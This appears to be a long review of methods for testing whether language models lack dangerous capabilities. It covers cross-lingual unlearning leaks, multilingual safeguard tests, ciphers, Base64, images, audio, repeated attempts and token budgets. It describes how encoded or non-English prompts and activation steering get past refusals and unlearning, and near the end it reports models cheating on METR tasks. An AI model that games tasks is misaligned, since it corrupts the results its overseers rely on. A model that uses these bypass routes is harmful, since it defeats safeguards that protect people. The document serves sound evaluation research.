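Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning spreads unevenly between languages. After their model had learned facts in English, unlearning them in English lowered its English score by 90 points, while unlearning them in Chinese lowered it by only 7, with a margin of error of 9. The effect also depends on the direction. A model taught in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions, but unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Russian lowered it by 16.

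In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used real facts instead of invented ones. They taught Llama-3.1-8B about events after its release, such as Hurricane Helene, in ten languages, then made it unlearn them in one language at a time. They scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. With one unlearning method, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, whereas unlearning in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

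Across the languages not used in the unlearning, all six methods scored lower on average than a model that had never learned the facts. That model scored 0.208, not zero, because wrong answers share some words with right ones. A tester who looked only at the averages might have missed this leak and declared the knowledge gone.

The effect of script appears in other work too. Lizzo and Heck tested seven combinations of language and script in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) and found that most unlearning methods failed outside the language used for unlearning. Their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), describes a Llama 3 model that, after unlearning in English, passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed it in Devanagari.

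The studies differ on paraphrases. Shao and colleagues found that rewording rarely brought back forgotten facts. Scores on reworded questions ranged from 3.7 percentage points below those on the originals to 1.6 points above. Skow and colleagues saw clear differences between wordings, but they measured the probability of the correct answer, which can rise without the model ever giving that answer. Shao and colleagues averaged over three rewordings, which could hide one that works, so their result offers some reassurance about typical rewordings but less about the most effective one.

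They also seem to disagree about whether it helps to tell a model to answer in another language. Xiang and colleagues' models did better when told to do this, while Shao and colleagues' did worse, with average scores falling from 0.066 to 0.024. The likely reason is that Xiang and colleagues had taught each model in a single language and asked it to answer in that language. Shao and colleagues had taught theirs in all ten languages, so switching only made answering harder. Testers seldom know which language a model learned something in, so they should request answers in the question's language and at least one likely alternative, often English.

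Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the facts. By shifting the model's internal activity in one direction as it answered, they recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another small model. They derived the direction from other facts but tuned the strength of the shift on the test questions, so the figures are closer to a maximum than to what an attacker could expect.

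### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

In all these unlearning studies, the researchers put the knowledge into the model before trying to suppress it, so they knew there was something to find. A model that never learned a fact will not produce it in Russian or in Devanagari script either, except by guessing. The 18% and 75% for RMU therefore don't measure how often a model that fails in English has the ability in another language.

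Lizzo and Heck add that a model may store facts from its original training differently from facts researchers add later. The main studies also used small models, with about 3 to 9 billion weights, and tested single facts. A dangerous task may require many facts and a long chain of reasoning, and a model might recall every fact in Russian but still be unable to complete the task in that language.

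How far the results carry over depends on why the developer believes the capability is absent. If the reason is unlearning, the results apply fairly directly, and a test only in the language used for unlearning is weak evidence. If the developer believes the model never learned the material, the work on facts available in one language is more relevant, because nobody had suppressed anything in those models. The most important languages to test are then those in which the material appears in the training data.

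### The joint test by government institutes

In February 2025 a network of government AI safety institutes published the first results of a joint test in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the replies, and people who knew each language then checked them.

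The test measured safeguards, and a reply was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of replies acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In privacy, however, English results were about 8 and 14% below those of the best other language.

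These figures are only indicative. They come from one run per language, after repeated runs in a few languages had given consistent results, and most languages had few human reviewers. They also cover only two models, which cannot represent all others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that it was much easier to get harmful replies from several open models in languages other than English, but that this was not true of others. It suggests that the difference depends more on safety training than on model size.

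These rates are not evidence that a model lacks a capability, since an acceptable reply may be a refusal. A nonsensical reply doesn't show that a safeguard worked, either. In one Telugu example, the model answered a question about a person's parents with a rambling reply, partly in English, about Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon. It revealed nothing private, but it also failed to address the question.

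The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a capability test in which a model attempted 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each in English and in Korean, for 800 attempts in total. Japan also compared results in Japanese and English. This kind of comparison could show whether a skill depends on language, but the document gives no success rates for either language.

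The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, come closer to testing whether a capability is absent. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they evaluate each release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For dangerous uses, they also test versions with the refusals removed. Including Serbian adds a second alphabet and a language with less training data, but the tests still omit most languages that users could choose.

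### Translation and grading errors

Tests of safeguards and capability both depend on correct translation. In the joint test, machine translation into Cantonese often mixed in Mandarin and needed heavy correction. Even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt was meant to invite a copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the reviewers judged Cantonese replies by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so a reply that helped the user would have been harmless.

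Translation is harder when the model uses tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's next exercise, which tested agents in nine languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Even in English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. In a capability test, such failures would look like evidence that the model could not do the task.

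Human checks can catch many of these errors. Bilingual reviewers of Lizzo and Heck's test questions passed between 93% and 99% of the translations, depending on the language. That is good enough to compare average scores, but in a dangerous-capability test with only 20 tasks, one bad translation affects 5% of the test. Testers should also confirm that the model can read the language, using the kind of reading check described in the next section. Llama-3.2-3B scored 25.2% on a four-option reading test in Somali, about the same as guessing, so its failures on other Somali tasks are almost no evidence of what it knows.

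Automated graders also make errors. In the ten-language test, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu replies and 10.6% of Mandarin replies. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader had missed the harmful information. In the exercise with agents, one grader disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second, which officially supported only English, disagreed in 23 to 41%. According to Seah and colleagues, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the graders were least reliable in some of the languages where the models were also weak.

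For a claim of absence, the errors that matter most are successes that the grader marks as failures, and a disagreement rate does not distinguish these from failures marked as successes. Skow and colleagues compared their grader with a human reader on 120 answers and found that the grader reported any disclosure of a forgotten fact 11.4 percentage points less often than the human did. A grader with that bias makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers can measure the bias in each language by having a fluent speaker regrade a random sample of the replies marked as failures.

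## Testing through ciphers, program code, images and sound

A model given a task as a cipher, program, image or recording must interpret the input before it can attempt the task. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the model could not interpret the input, as with the photograph of the methane question.

These channels can also raise a score. A diagram may show more clearly than a paragraph how parts connect, and a program states a procedure less ambiguously than prose. An encoded request may get past refusal training or unlearning that mostly affects plain wording, much as prompts in Devanagari got past the unlearning of facts in romanised Hindi. Testers therefore cannot assume that plain English gives the highest score.

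### Reading checks

A reading check is a set of harmless tasks that testers put through a channel to see whether the model can understand and answer in it at all. The harmless tasks should resemble the dangerous one in length, format and type of reasoning. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of four conditions, using a version of the model without safeguards:

| Successes in 100 attempts | Plain text | Cipher |
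|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous task | 0 | 0 |

The 80 successes show that the model can follow plain-text requests of this kind and answer in a form the marker accepts. Its zero successes on the dangerous task in plain text are therefore some evidence that it cannot do the task, at least with this much elicitation.

The 20 successes show that the model can sometimes read the cipher, but that the cipher removes three quarters of its successes. This makes the zero on the dangerous task much weaker evidence. Unlearning might block the dangerous ability only in plain text, where the model would otherwise succeed in 10% of attempts. If the cipher again removes three quarters of the successes, the model will succeed in 2.5% of attempts in cipher, and the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. In a channel that the model reads as well as plain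 text, that chance would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, less than 1 in 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the cipher reduces performance equally on both kinds of task. If the dangerous task is longer or depends more on exact details, the loss will be larger, and the zero result will be even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The score of zero in the cipher does support a narrower claim, that people who use this cipher with this version of the model will rarely succeed. That may change if a new version decodes better. If the model had failed every harmless task in the cipher, testers should report that it could not read the cipher, instead of counting the result as evidence that it lacks the capability.

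### How well models decode

Success at decoding depends heavily on both the cipher and the model. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models three examples of each of nine ciphers and asked them to decode new messages exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, at 45%. It decoded 83% of messages in ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, but only 2% in the Vigenère cipher, where a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter. OpenAI's o1 had a lower average but decoded 32% of messages in a cipher that swaps neighbouring characters, compared with Claude's 7%. Testers therefore can't rank ciphers by difficulty once and reuse the ranking for every model.

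Those models are now old, but recent ones still differ widely. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), GPT-6 Sol recovered 94% of instructions hidden under layers of encoding, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered 36%.

The score also depends on how much error the grader allows. *Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, asked models to encode and decode Base64 without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the strings exactly right and 91.6% at least 95% right. Near misses may be good enough for an English request, because a reader can guess a misspelt word, but a wrong character in a password or a chemical formula can ruin the answer. Longer messages are also harder to decode perfectly. If a model decodes each character correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will decode about 37% of 100-character messages perfectly but fewer than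 1 in 20,000 messages of 1,000 characters.

Answering in a cipher is a separate skill from reading one. Most models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o wrote out every letter substitution when decoding a message and got it right, but skipped this step when encoding one and got it wrong. Testers can avoid relying on a model's encoding skill by putting the question in the cipher and asking for the answer in plain text.

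Evaluators also need to decide what help the model gets. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to identify the language behind an invented cipher, and for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French it consistently guessed English. A real user could state the language and explain the cipher. A model that can run programs can also decode Base64 exactly with a line of code, so a poor result without tools is weak evidence of what the model can do for users who have them.

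Safeguards can interfere even with harmless decoding. *Base64Bench* left out three Claude models because they declined the task or set off filters too often. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, could not evaluate GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason. The five models it evaluated broke between 65% and 86% of the first set of tasks, so recording the two blocked models as failures would have badly understated what such models can do. Where possible, testers should run reading checks on a version of the model without safeguards.

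### Sorting answers into four states

In October 2026 an independent researcher published a way to separate refusals from misunderstandings. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, took 300 harmful requests and rewrote each in six altered forms. Five small open-weight models answered all 2,100 prompts, and a grading system put each answer into one of four states:

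- **Harmful compliance:** the model understood the request and gave usable help.
- **Safe response:** the model understood and gave no such help.
- **Comprehension failure:** the model misunderstood the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the answer was empty, garbled or otherwise impossible to classify.

The table shows the results for plain text and four of the altered forms, some of which also contained emojis.

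| Form of request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 0.7% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 1.3% |

Judged by harmful compliance alone, the models looked safest in Base64, but mainly because they failed to understand the requests. Maddula found that none of the 343 requests that had led to harmful help in plain text did so in Base64, but 299 of them led to comprehension failures and only 34 to safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, gave harmful help with 91% of plain requests and with none in Base64, where it misunderstood 97%. Its responses sometimes stated that it had decoded a message about hacking and then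 gave a recipe for tomato sauce, so such statements are poor evidence that a model has read a message.

A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, returned nothing for the 300 Base64 requests. Maddula reran 46 of its prompts, including 22 that had come back empty, without the test's limit on output length and got an answer to every one, so the limit had caused the empty responses.

The study included no harmless control prompts, so it cannot show whether the models struggled with altered text in general or only with harmful requests in that form. Maddula took a single answer per prompt. The five main models had only 3 to 9 billion weights and ran in compressed versions, which may have made them worse at reading. Larger models might therefore understand far more of the same prompts.

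The boundary between the states is also uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with 93 of 100 labels in a random sample, but with only 15 of 25 in a sample chosen from the harder cases. The reviewer also checked 29 answers labelled as comprehension failures in the three forms that were hardest for models to read, and judged six to be safe responses and two to be harmful compliance. Mistaking harmful compliance for a comprehension failure is the grading error that matters most for a claim that a model lacks a capability. The study also counts a short refusal as a safe response, even though the refusal does not show that the model understood the request.

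For a capability test, testers would also need to split the safe responses into refusals and honest attempts that failed.

### Program code

A test can present the question as code, require the answer in code, or both. To answer a question written as code, the model must parse the syntax and follow how values change from line to line. To answer in code, it must produce a program that runs, so it can reason correctly and still fail because of a missing bracket or an answer cut off halfway.

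Code can make a task easier because it leaves less room for different wordings. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) points out that the grammar of a programming language allows fewer ways to express a step than prose, in which the same step could be written as "reuse previous states" or "work backward from the target". In its comparison, reasoning in code was no worse than reasoning in ordinary language.

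A more direct test keeps the problem fixed and changes only how it is written. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 questions about how many outputs of a logic circuit would change if one input flipped, and wrote each in 15 equivalent forms, including structured and code-like ones. A simulator computed the answers from the circuits, so each question had the same right answer in every form. The models' performance still varied substantially between forms.

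A model's score can depend heavily on whether it reasons in text or writes code. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of questions about diagrams, a model solved none of 240 items when it reasoned in text and 216 of them when it wrote code. A tester who had tried only text reasoning would have had 240 failures as evidence for the false claim that the model could not answer such questions.

Code does not help every model, though. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on equivalent versions of the same mathematical problems and found that working through code made some of them, including Meta's Llama, more sensitive to which version they received. If a dangerous task involves calculation or a procedure, testers should try it both with and without code.

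### Images

The simplest way to isolate the effect of an image is to give the model the same problem once as text and once as a picture of that text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) added a useful third condition, in which the model first transcribes the picture and then receives its own transcription as an ordinary text question. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the small models tested in the second paper.

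| Source and problems | Model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, harder maths | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 52.9 |
| Lau and colleagues, harder maths | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 76.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, school maths | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, school maths | InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |

In all four cases the model did at least as well from its own transcription as from the original text. It could read the picture and do the maths separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. A reading check should therefore include harmless problems that the model must solve from the image, as well as transcription.

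Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers were on problems it had transcribed correctly. That figure makes the effect of the image look larger than it was, because the model made 144 errors on 500 images and roughly 122 on the same problems in text. The results from the model's own transcriptions are better evidence of that effect.

The two studies differ on whether shorter answers explain the gap. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote much less when the question was an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 32 characters, compared with 618 for text, so it was skipping the working. Training it on its own written solutions raised its score on images of school maths from 31% to 93%. Lau and colleagues still found a gap after checking for differences in answer length. They prompted the models to reason in every condition, which may partly explain why their average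 gap was only 7 percentage points, while some of Sun and colleagues' gaps exceeded 60.

Either way, testers can recover most of the loss by asking the model for a transcription and then submitting it as a new question. In Sun and colleagues' tests, asking for a transcription and an answer in one reply often lowered scores, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on school maths fell to 18%. A transcription can also omit something the task needs. Several models scored zero on programming problems after transcribing them, probably because the transcriptions dropped the indentation.

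Newer models still lose accuracy on difficult questions when the questions are shown as images. On graduate-level science, Lau and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy fell from 82.0% with text to 77.8% with images, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 76.1% to 66.0%. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and that accuracy was lowest with handwriting. A check with neatly typed images therefore does not cover photographs of handwritten notes.

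Pictures of objects test a different skill from pictures of text. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "gas tank" in exam questions with pictures of what they name. All 42 models did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points, although two people choosing from four options identified about 90% of the pictured concepts. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10 points on average, and the others lost 26. Adding blank images to the original text made almost no difference, and pictures of the written words caused a much smaller loss than pictures of objects, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising the objects.

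Hua and colleagues then compared these losses with results from *SEAM* (2025), which presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs both in standard text notation and as drawings. Across eight models, the loss on one test was almost uncorrelated with the loss on the other. A reading check for a chemistry task should therefore use drawings of harmless molecules, since success with photographs or chessboards would be weak evidence that a model can read them.

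Models sometimes answer better when given images. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of questions about scientific papers from the extracted text and 77% from pictures of the pages, even after Sun and colleagues removed the questions that depended on tables and figures. They suggest that the models had seen many such pages in training. *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) found that adding a drawing of a network of facts to its written description improved most models' answers, though Gemini 3 Flash gained only about 3 points.

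A model can also answer with an image. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. The drawings missed about 6% of the details on a checklist, and the descriptions missed 45%. In a controlled version, the researchers taught two smaller models to draw invented people by name. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than chance on questions about hair and eye colour. If a dangerous task depends on knowing what something looks like, a model's drawings may reveal knowledge that its written answers don't.

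### Sound

With speech, the model must recognise the words and keep track of them without a written text to refer back to. If it also has to answer aloud in real time, it may have to start speaking before it has finished reasoning, and it cannot take back what it has said.

Early voice models lost a lot of accuracy when tested through speech. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-4o scored 92% on reasoning questions in text, while its voice version scored 66% when both question and answer were spoken. With written questions and spoken answers, the voice version scored 74%, so speaking the answers accounted for much of the loss. A pipeline that transcribed the question, answered it in text and read the answer aloud lost very little accuracy.

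Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, found a much wider gap on harder tasks. The best text models scored 54.0% and the best voice models scored 11.3%. This gap does not measure the effect of sound alone, because the voice models were different models that developers had built to reply quickly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *XModBench*, gave each model the same content as text, images and audio. Even the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did substantially worse with audio than with text.

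The gap has since narrowed quickly for the best models. By June 2026 the top voice model scored 97.1% on the spoken questions from 2024, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 at finding answers to spoken questions and 0.589 when given accurate transcripts. Other models remain far behind. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Gemini 3.8 answered 81% of a set of spoken maths problems and MiMo-Audio answered 5%. A reading check on last year's model, or on another developer's, therefore doesn't show how the model under test would do on the same check.

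An average score can also hide a type of question that a model fails completely. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on puzzles about who is lying, in which each person comments on the honesty of another. Both models answered at chance when the puzzles were spoken, although one got 92% right in text. On most other question types, the difference between speech and text was below 8 points. A check using only simple spoken questions would have passed both models and missed that they could not keep track of several named people in spoken questions.

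A model can also get a good score without using the recording. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a model that scored 57.9% on questions it received as both audio and text. When the researchers replaced the audio, the score fell only to about 55%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.7%. Testers can catch this problem by rerunning part of the reading check with blank or mismatched audio. If the score barely changes, the check has not shown that the model can hear the question.

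Sound can improve performance when it carries information that the words do not. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni identified the metre of Persian poems 20% of the time from recordings and 10% from text, although it did worse with audio on most other tasks. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), a smaller model in the same family gained 34 points from speech on questions where tone or other sounds could matter, though part of the gain came from how it formatted its answers. A transcript would leave out some of the information these tasks depend on, so testers have to use the recordings.

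## Testing through long conversations, tools and repeated attempts

Most of the tests described so far gave a model one question and graded one answer. A real user can point out a mistake, split the task into steps, connect the model to a command line, or start again. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other methods that need less human effort, such as picking the best of several answers, building a scaffold around the model, or having several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

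### Success within k tries

The earlier cyberattack example assumed that each attempt had the same independent chance of success. If that chance is p, each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1% and k is 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who tries once will almost certainly miss a capability that a user who tries a hundred times will probably find.

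Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves every time. A bank that wants a dependable assistant cares about pass^k, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on pass@k, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the single-try rate and too often base it on one run.

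One run can easily miss a capability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time.

### When the formula misleads

Attempts are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, repeating the prompt reveals nothing new. In a joint test by several governments, described below, two models failed one task in all ten attempts, apparently because their virtual machine could not download a file they needed. More attempts on that machine would probably have failed too.

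The formula is also inaccurate when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a model that solved 7.7% of a set of security challenges with one try and 9.6% with two. With p at 7.7%, the formula predicts 14.8% for two tries. The prediction is too high because a model tends to solve the same easy tasks on both tries and fail the same hard ones. In *Bank-World* (2026), which gave models eight attempts at each of 25 harmless banking tasks, a model called Sol completed eight tasks on every attempt, twelve on only some attempts and five on none.

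Testers can avoid this error by applying the formula to each task separately and then averaging the results. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts to confirm that the formula works well for single tasks. The average over all tasks usually improved much more slowly, because a few tasks had extremely low success rates. Such tasks are easy to mistake for impossible ones. If p is 0.1%, a hundred tries will all fail about 90% of the time, but two thousand will produce at least one success about 86% of the time.

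A user must also be able to retry and to recognise a success. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) allows only one try where the environment keeps its state, since an attacker cannot reset somebody else's server after a failed attack. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works, but a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) quotes a finding that common methods of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred samples when there is no automatic check.

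The formula can also underestimate the user's chances, because a user who learns from each failure may have a much better chance on the tenth try than on the first.

### Feedback, retries and token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, including input and output. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a summary replaced older material when the conversation grew too long. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, in medicine, its score). In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

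The table shows average results across the models. The second column gives the gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget from the usual published level to the study's maximum, and the third gives the gain from allowing more than one submission. These gains overlap, so adding them together would count some of the improvement twice. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens.

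| Benchmark | Larger budget | More submissions | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | +11.7 | +6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 | +14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

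More submissions raised success rates on every benchmark, but the benefit of feedback varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether the model was right and 9.3 points without it. The 9.3 figure overstates the gain for a user who cannot check answers, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

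Ten short runs did better than one long run on average, but three of the newer models did worse with short runs on FrontierMath. Hard problems may need more work than a short run allows. Testers who want the model's best performance should try both short and long runs.

Larger token budgets have made a large difference in cybersecurity. AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost about $10, so the non-expert with $1,000 in the earlier example could afford about 100 runs.

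The effect is largest on long tasks. A model's time horizon here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The simulated corporate attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded only failures.

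For this reason, AISI recommends reporting success as a curve over the budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound.

Testers often draw the curve from one set of long runs by counting how many had succeeded by each point. METR points out that the results may differ from those of runs given a smaller budget at the start, because a model may choose a different strategy for a day of work than for a week. METR therefore suggests telling the model its budget and how its work will be scored.

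### Limits to what more effort buys

Better scaffolds and more tokens do not always help. In February 2026 METR compared its own simple, general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. It found no statistically significant difference in time horizon for either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon estimate.

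By contrast, the Naptime scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance. METR's specialised scaffolds probably added less partly because its simple ones already let the model act, see the result and try again. Most of METR's tasks also differed from security research. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar divide within cybersecurity, where larger budgets raised success on attack challenges but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks.

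AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. That would fit the HealthBench results, where larger budgets added almost nothing. Extra submissions and separate runs still helped a lot on HealthBench, so a flat curve for longer runs is weak evidence that other kinds of effort would fail.

Tools also create new ways to cheat. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

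Counting cheating as failure is risky when testers want to show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Testers should close the shortcut and run the task again before they treat the attempt as evidence of inability. For a normal score, counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since the model did not do the intended task.

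### The cybersecurity part of the joint test

The government institutes' test of agents in several languages also had a cybersecurity part, which varied the test settings one at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models (Model E and Model F) on 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode, which proved much easier. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with tools for running system commands (bash) and Python programs. The temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 0.7.

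| Setting | Variations | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | More reasoning instructions, or step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | No significant effect overall |
| Tools | Python or bash tools removed | No significant effect overall, but far more tokens used |

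The new prompts generally lowered scores slightly. On Intercode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with the extra reasoning instructions and 62.8% with the worked example. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%, respectively. Removing a tool had little effect, partly because the programs were still installed on the machine. The models worked around the missing tool, for example by running system commands from inside a Python script. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

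Temperature had a clearer effect on Model E than on Model F. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the variety of Model E's actions on Intercode by about 142% and lowered its average score by about 39%. Other settings that limited unlikely word choices may explain why Model F changed less.

Doubling the token limit hardly improved Model E's results on Cybench, even though about 81% of its failed attempts had reached the limit. The model often repeated the same reasoning without making progress. Model F usually stopped working on the task long before the limit. AISI's results with newer models show that this pattern does not hold generally, so testers need to recheck the effect of the budget for each generation.

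Repeated attempts mattered more than most of the settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. With one attempt per task, testers would have recorded many of these tasks as failures.

Some failures came from the test itself. One prompt gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts or similar faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but they could still make a model look less capable than it was.

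The small effect of the prompts is limited evidence about what a skilled user could achieve. Seah and colleagues compared only two alternative prompts in detail, on two models, and the confidence intervals were wide. Neither came from an expert who had studied the model's failures on a particular task and adapted the prompt to them.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Adaptive testing needs a different way of counting samples. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define one sample as a whole attempt at a task, including the model's actions, what happens in its environment, and any messages from the user. By this definition, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each depending on the last answer, has produced one sample.

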